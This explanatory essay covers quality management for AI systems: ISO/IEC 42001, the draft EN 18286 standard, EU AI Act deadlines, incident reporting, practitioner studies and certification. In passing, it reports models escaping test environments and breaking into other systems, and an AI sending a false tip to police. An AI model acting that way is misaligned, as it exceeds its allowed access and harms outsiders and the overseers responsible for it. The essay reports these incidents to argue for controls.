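An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 writes an AI policy, assesses its risks and works through an annex of 38 controls on subjects such as data, documentation and the effects of its systems on people. It may omit controls if it explains why. The standard sets no required level of accuracy, and two organisations that comply with it may work differently.

The freedom to choose controls does not suit a law on product safety. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office said in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final text of the AI Act, and a standard written for the Act may not let providers pick from a list of controls. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, adds that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns what an organisation is able to do, while the European standard concerns whether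 each AI system meets the law.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) is the most detailed public source on the European standard's clauses. National standards bodies circulated this draft for comment from October 2025, and the final text may differ.

The draft changes two definitions that matter a good deal for trained models. In the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, quality is the *degree* to which a product's characteristics fulfil requirements. The draft drops "degree" and counts only regulatory requirements. If the law required a classifier to find 90% of fractures, one that found 95% would be no better in this sense than one that found 91%. Because customers' wishes do not count, a program for ranking job applicants could have good quality even if recruiters found it useless.

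The draft also changes the definition of "requirement". ISO's definition includes needs that are "generally implied", such as the need for a pump not to catch fire. The draft removes those words and leaves only needs that are "stated and obligatory". That makes it harder to record a nonconformity when a model does something harmful that nobody thought to prohibit. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring providers to act on new risks they discover through monitoring, whatever their specifications contain.

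### What a provider does when a model fails

A device maker would recognise the draft's procedure for nonconformities. The provider controls and corrects the problem and deals with its consequences. It determines how severe and widespread the problem is, including whether its other AI systems have it. It then looks for the causes, decides whether it needs to remove them, takes corrective action in proportion to the severity, and reviews whether the action worked. CEN-CENELEC adapted this procedure from clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, so the requirements are much the same in both standards.

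The draft also allows for faults measured by how often they occur. A provider's procedures must define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives: a single event, a number of events within a set period, a gradual shift in performance, or a result outside a tolerance. The X-ray company could open a file after one missed fracture that led to a death, after 20 complaints in a month about children's X-rays, or when sensitivity fell below the limit on its control chart. This largely answers Santhanam's doubt that anyone can define a defect in a learned model, though the provider still has to choose the numbers.

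The verification clause is less precise. Test plans need "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result, and the provider must describe the test conditions well enough for others to reproduce them. The clause does not mention sample size or confidence. Suppose the X-ray company accepts any classifier that misses no more than 10% of the fractures in its test. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 89% would pass about 45% of the time if the test contained 100 fractures, and about 17% if it contained 1,000. A test of either size seems to satisfy the clause. A companion standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, may be stricter.

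Requirements for an AI system must be complete, unambiguous, verifiable and free of conflicts. The requirements for a narrow classifier might come close to meeting these criteria, but those for a general chatbot would not, because documents like OpenAI's Model Spec leave so much to judgement.

The draft's largest gap is in its treatment of training. It defines training as a process that determines a model's parameters, but it has no counterpart to the ISO 13485 rule that manufacturers validate a process whose output they cannot fully check. Under the draft, the provider verifies and validates the finished system. If a provider trained ten classifiers with different seeds and only one passed, no clause explicitly requires the results of the other nine. The draft also does not define common-cause variation or explain how to establish the cause of a learned behaviour. An auditor would have little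 guidance from the text in judging whether an investigation was good enough.

For systems that keep learning after release, CEN-CENELEC's draft treats planned changes as a kind of maintenance. A provider can describe these changes in advance, along with the expected performance, test limits, an update procedure and an assessment of their combined effect. This description is close to an American predetermined change control plan, but most of it is optional, and the draft does not specify which earlier version a provider should compare an update with. Small losses in performance could therefore add up over several updates unless the provider guarded against this.

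### Who has to comply, and when

EN 18286 is voluntary, and its legal value comes from the Commission citing it in the *Official Journal of the European Union*. Authorities presume that a provider who follows a cited standard meets the corresponding part of the law, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October 2026, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced it five days later.

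The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law's recitals, on EUR-Lex, mention the delayed preparation of standards. Stand-alone systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). High-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers has until 2 August 2028.

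Even then, an outsider will not always check the quality system. Smith explains that most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves, but an independent body must assess some biometric systems. The way Europe writes these standards is also under scrutiny. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) appeared on 27 November, six weeks after the first citation.

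Article 17 does not apply to a general-purpose model as such. It would apply to OpenAI if OpenAI sold a program for ranking job applicants, and to a small company that built such a program on OpenAI's model. Under the draft, the small company would have to set criteria for choosing its supplier, monitor the supplier's performance and verify what it receives. The company could test the model's answers, but OpenAI seems very unlikely to let every such customer inspect its training.

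Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply, an incident report resembles a CAPA file. It should include a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including any safeguards that failed. The first report is due within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code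 of Practice* (2026), a provider must also assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in which models had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act does not cover a stage at which these models have already affected outsiders. Unlike a car prototype crashed on a closed track, a model in a badly isolated test can harm the public.

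### What practitioners report

Researchers have mostly studied quality work on machine learning by interviewing the people who do it. For *What is Software Quality for AI Engineers?*, Golendukhina, Lenarduzzi and Felderer (2022) interviewed representatives of ten small and medium-sized Austrian companies and identified 12 issues in developing machine-learning components. For *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté and colleagues (2024) conducted 37 interviews, then surveyed other practitioners to check the results. They catalogued 18 recurring quality issues, with their causes and consequences, and 24 ways of dealing with them.

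The catalogue suggests that faults in these systems, like those in factories, fall into recognisable kinds, and that engineers reuse remedies. But the causes are practitioners' own explanations, and nobody tested them by removing each cause to see whether the fault went away. Interviews also cannot show how often these problems occur across the industry.

Data problems seem the most similar to those in a factory. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States who worked on high-stakes uses such as health and farming. About 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes further trouble later on, often long after anyone could easily have fixed it. The paper's title, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, gives part of the explanation. A car factory would have similar trouble if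 it neglected to inspect incoming steel because its best engineers preferred design work.

Rismani and colleagues (2023) asked more directly whether methods from safety engineering would suit machine-learning teams. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, they interviewed 30 practitioners about how they managed social and ethical risks, and showed them two methods. One was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part or step could fail and usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives a priority:

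priority = severity × occurrence × detection

A missed fracture in a child might score 8 × 4 × 7 = 224, so the team would deal with it before a slow-loading screen that scored 2 × 6 × 1 = 12.

The other method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the losses a team wants to prevent. The team diagrams the people and machines that control the system, and asks how each instruction could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon. STPA can reveal accidents in which no part fails, such as when a doctor trusts a program outside its intended use.

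The practitioners thought FMEA and STPA could give useful structure to work that was often inconsistent, but they expected trouble fitting the methods into a fast-moving industry. These were first reactions, and the study did not test whether teams that used either method released safer products.

### The "alchemy" dispute

Engineers within machine learning had already argued over whether the field understood its own methods well enough. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. In his speech he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, dyes and glass, but said their theories were wrong. Alchemy might be good enough for sharing photographs, he said, but not for systems that govern health care or public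 debate.

In one of the talk's examples, a team's error rate rose from below 25% to almost 100% after someone in another group changed how a software library rounded numbers. Rahimi took this as a sign that the methods were fragile. A quality manager would also see a special cause and a missing change control procedure, since nobody had told the team about the change.

Another example was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Engineers used it because it worked. Its inventors had said that it kept the distribution of those signals stable, but Rahimi complained that nobody had properly established this.

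Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering often comes before theory, as when people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. He added that researchers had once neglected neural networks for years because the theory was weak, even though the networks worked. In a follow-up, Rahimi and Recht stressed that they wanted simple, careful experiments that would let engineers build on one another's work, not just more theorems.

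LeCun is right about the history, and the same pattern holds in quality management. Nicolas Appert was preserving food in sealed, heated jars half a century before Louis Pasteur explained why it kept. Esty and Meyer (1922) measured how long heat takes to kill the most resistant spores only after botulism from canned olives killed Americans in 1919 and 1920. Canning was useful without that knowledge, but canners needed it to hold the failure rate to a level too low to observe. Similarly, a developer can release a useful model without understanding it, but will struggle to support a claim that it fails catastrophically only once in a billion uses.

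Rahimi's demand for simple experiments also turned out to be reasonable. Santurkar and colleagues (2018) added shifting noise to the signals after batch normalisation to make their distribution unstable. The networks still trained almost as well, so the accepted explanation was probably wrong, although the technique worked.

### Progress by trial and error

Engineers often find better training methods by trying many and keeping what works, and some worry that written procedures would slow this down. Some evidence from older industries supports this worry. Benner and Tushman (2002) followed American paint and photography companies over 20 years, comparing their ISO 9000 certifications with their patents. As companies took up process management, more of their patents built on what they already knew, at the expense of exploring new ground. This was a bad time for photography companies to concentrate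 on improving film, because digital photography was about to replace it. However, patents are only a rough measure of innovation, and two industries may not be typical.

The finding is a good reason not to make researchers file a change request for every experiment. ISO 13485 does not require that either, since design control starts when a company decides to develop a product, and much exploratory work comes before that decision. A developer can let engineers experiment freely on small models and apply formal checks to what it releases.

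Large developers already do much of this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie safeguards to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. After the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added behavioural problems to its reasons for blocking a release. These checks have not stopped either company from producing new models quickly. However, the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and the false tip to the Philadelphia police happened outside ordinary product use, so a check just before release comes too late to prevent some harm. Experiments in which a model can act on the outside world need their own controls.

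### Know-how that nobody writes down

Some of the skill in training models is tacit, meaning that people can't write it all down. Godbole and colleagues at Google (2023) wrote their *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* partly because experts got far better results than beginners with what looked like the same methods, and rarely documented how. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who ran models in production and found that "undocumented tribal knowledge" was one of their problems. When the people who had built a model left, others could not always tell why it worked.

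The sociologist Harry Collins (1974) found the same thing in physics. British laboratories were trying to build a new kind of laser, and none succeeded from published descriptions alone. They needed contact with somebody who had already built one.

Factories also depend on tacit skill. No written procedure can fully describe how to make a good weld, and inspecting a finished weld may not reveal every weakness. Manufacturers therefore write down what they can, such as the current, the filler metal and the joint, and have each welder make a test piece, which an inspector bends or cuts open. The draft of EN 18286 similarly requires providers to determine what competence each role needs and to keep evidence of it. A developer could give a new engineer the written recipe for a small reference model and check whether the result fell within the usual range. If it did not, there would be a problem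 with either the engineer's work or the recipe.

Tacit skill is a more serious objection if the experts are mistaken about their own methods. Shankar and colleagues also describe engineers who made up an explanation for an improvement after seeing it. This happens in factories too, as with the engineer who blamed a spring for stiff injector pens. An easy precaution is to record the expected result, and the reason for expecting it, before starting the run.

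### Records that fall behind the work

Documents written by hand soon go out of date if a developer changes its data, prompts and settings every week. Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards, the short descriptions published with models, on Hugging Face. Authors usually filled in the section on training but often left the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact empty. Most of these authors had no quality system and no duty to keep one, so the study is better evidence of what people do voluntarily than of what a company could do.

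Large training runs can leave much better records. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, its engineers kept a logbook, which the company published in 2022. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. The engineers also recorded changes during the run, including lowering the learning rate after the loss diverged and trying a different optimizer, which did not help. For its Llama 3 model, Meta (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

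The OPT logbook supports both sides. The engineers worked by trial and error, and no auditor would call the run a validated process. But they recorded their work as they did it, and outsiders can still follow their reasoning.

Software can automatically record the settings, code version and data for every run, which makes a training pipeline easier to document than a workshop full of hand tools. The draft calls for providers to make each version of a system identifiable and recommends linking it to specific models and datasets. But software cannot supply the reasons for a change, which later investigators often need. A full list of code changes would have shown that Anthropic's engineers removed their workaround in August 2025, but not that the workaround was also hiding a compiler fault.

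### What a certificate covers

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A separate company audits the organisation. Its auditors first read the organisation's documents, then interview staff and sample records to check whether the organisation follows those documents. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It applies only to the activities and products listed in its scope.

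Several large AI companies have announced certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use other companies' models. Anthropic followed in January 2025. Google Cloud holds one, and Microsoft obtained one for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each certificate means that the company had a system for managing AI within the stated scope, and that the auditor's samples showed it in use. It does not mean that the auditor found any model accurate, honest or safe.

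Anthropic had held its certificate for about seven months when three faults in its servers began to degrade Claude's answers, and for about 18 months when Claude sent the false tip. A buyer should therefore not treat certification as evidence that serious failures will be rare or quickly detected. The certificate may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many problems the management system prevented.

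Studies of ISO 9001, the general standard on which many later ones draw, provide much more evidence on what certification does. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared certified and similar uncertified companies in a sample of nearly 1,000 in California. After certification, companies were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) found that American manufacturers' financial performance improved after they sought certification, although the size and timing of the improvement depended on the comparison group.

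Matching reduces but can't remove the risk that certified companies were already better run, since a manager who seeks certification may be improving other things at the same time. Sales and survival are also indirect evidence about defects, because a certificate can increase sales merely because large customers demand one.

How a company uses ISO 9000 seems to matter more than whether it is certified. Naveh and Marcus (2005) surveyed quality managers and found better operating performance at companies that used the standard in their daily work and as a starting point for further changes. A company that wrote its procedures for the auditor and then ignored them could expect little benefit.

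The worst case is a company that deceives its auditor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, was approving its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never tested an implant or examined the company's purchasing records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

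European law now requires the bodies that certify medical device makers to visit them unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly choose a few released models at random, rerun an old evaluation on the stored weights, and compare the scores with those on file. The auditor could also pick a closed corrective action and ask to see the test that justified closing it.
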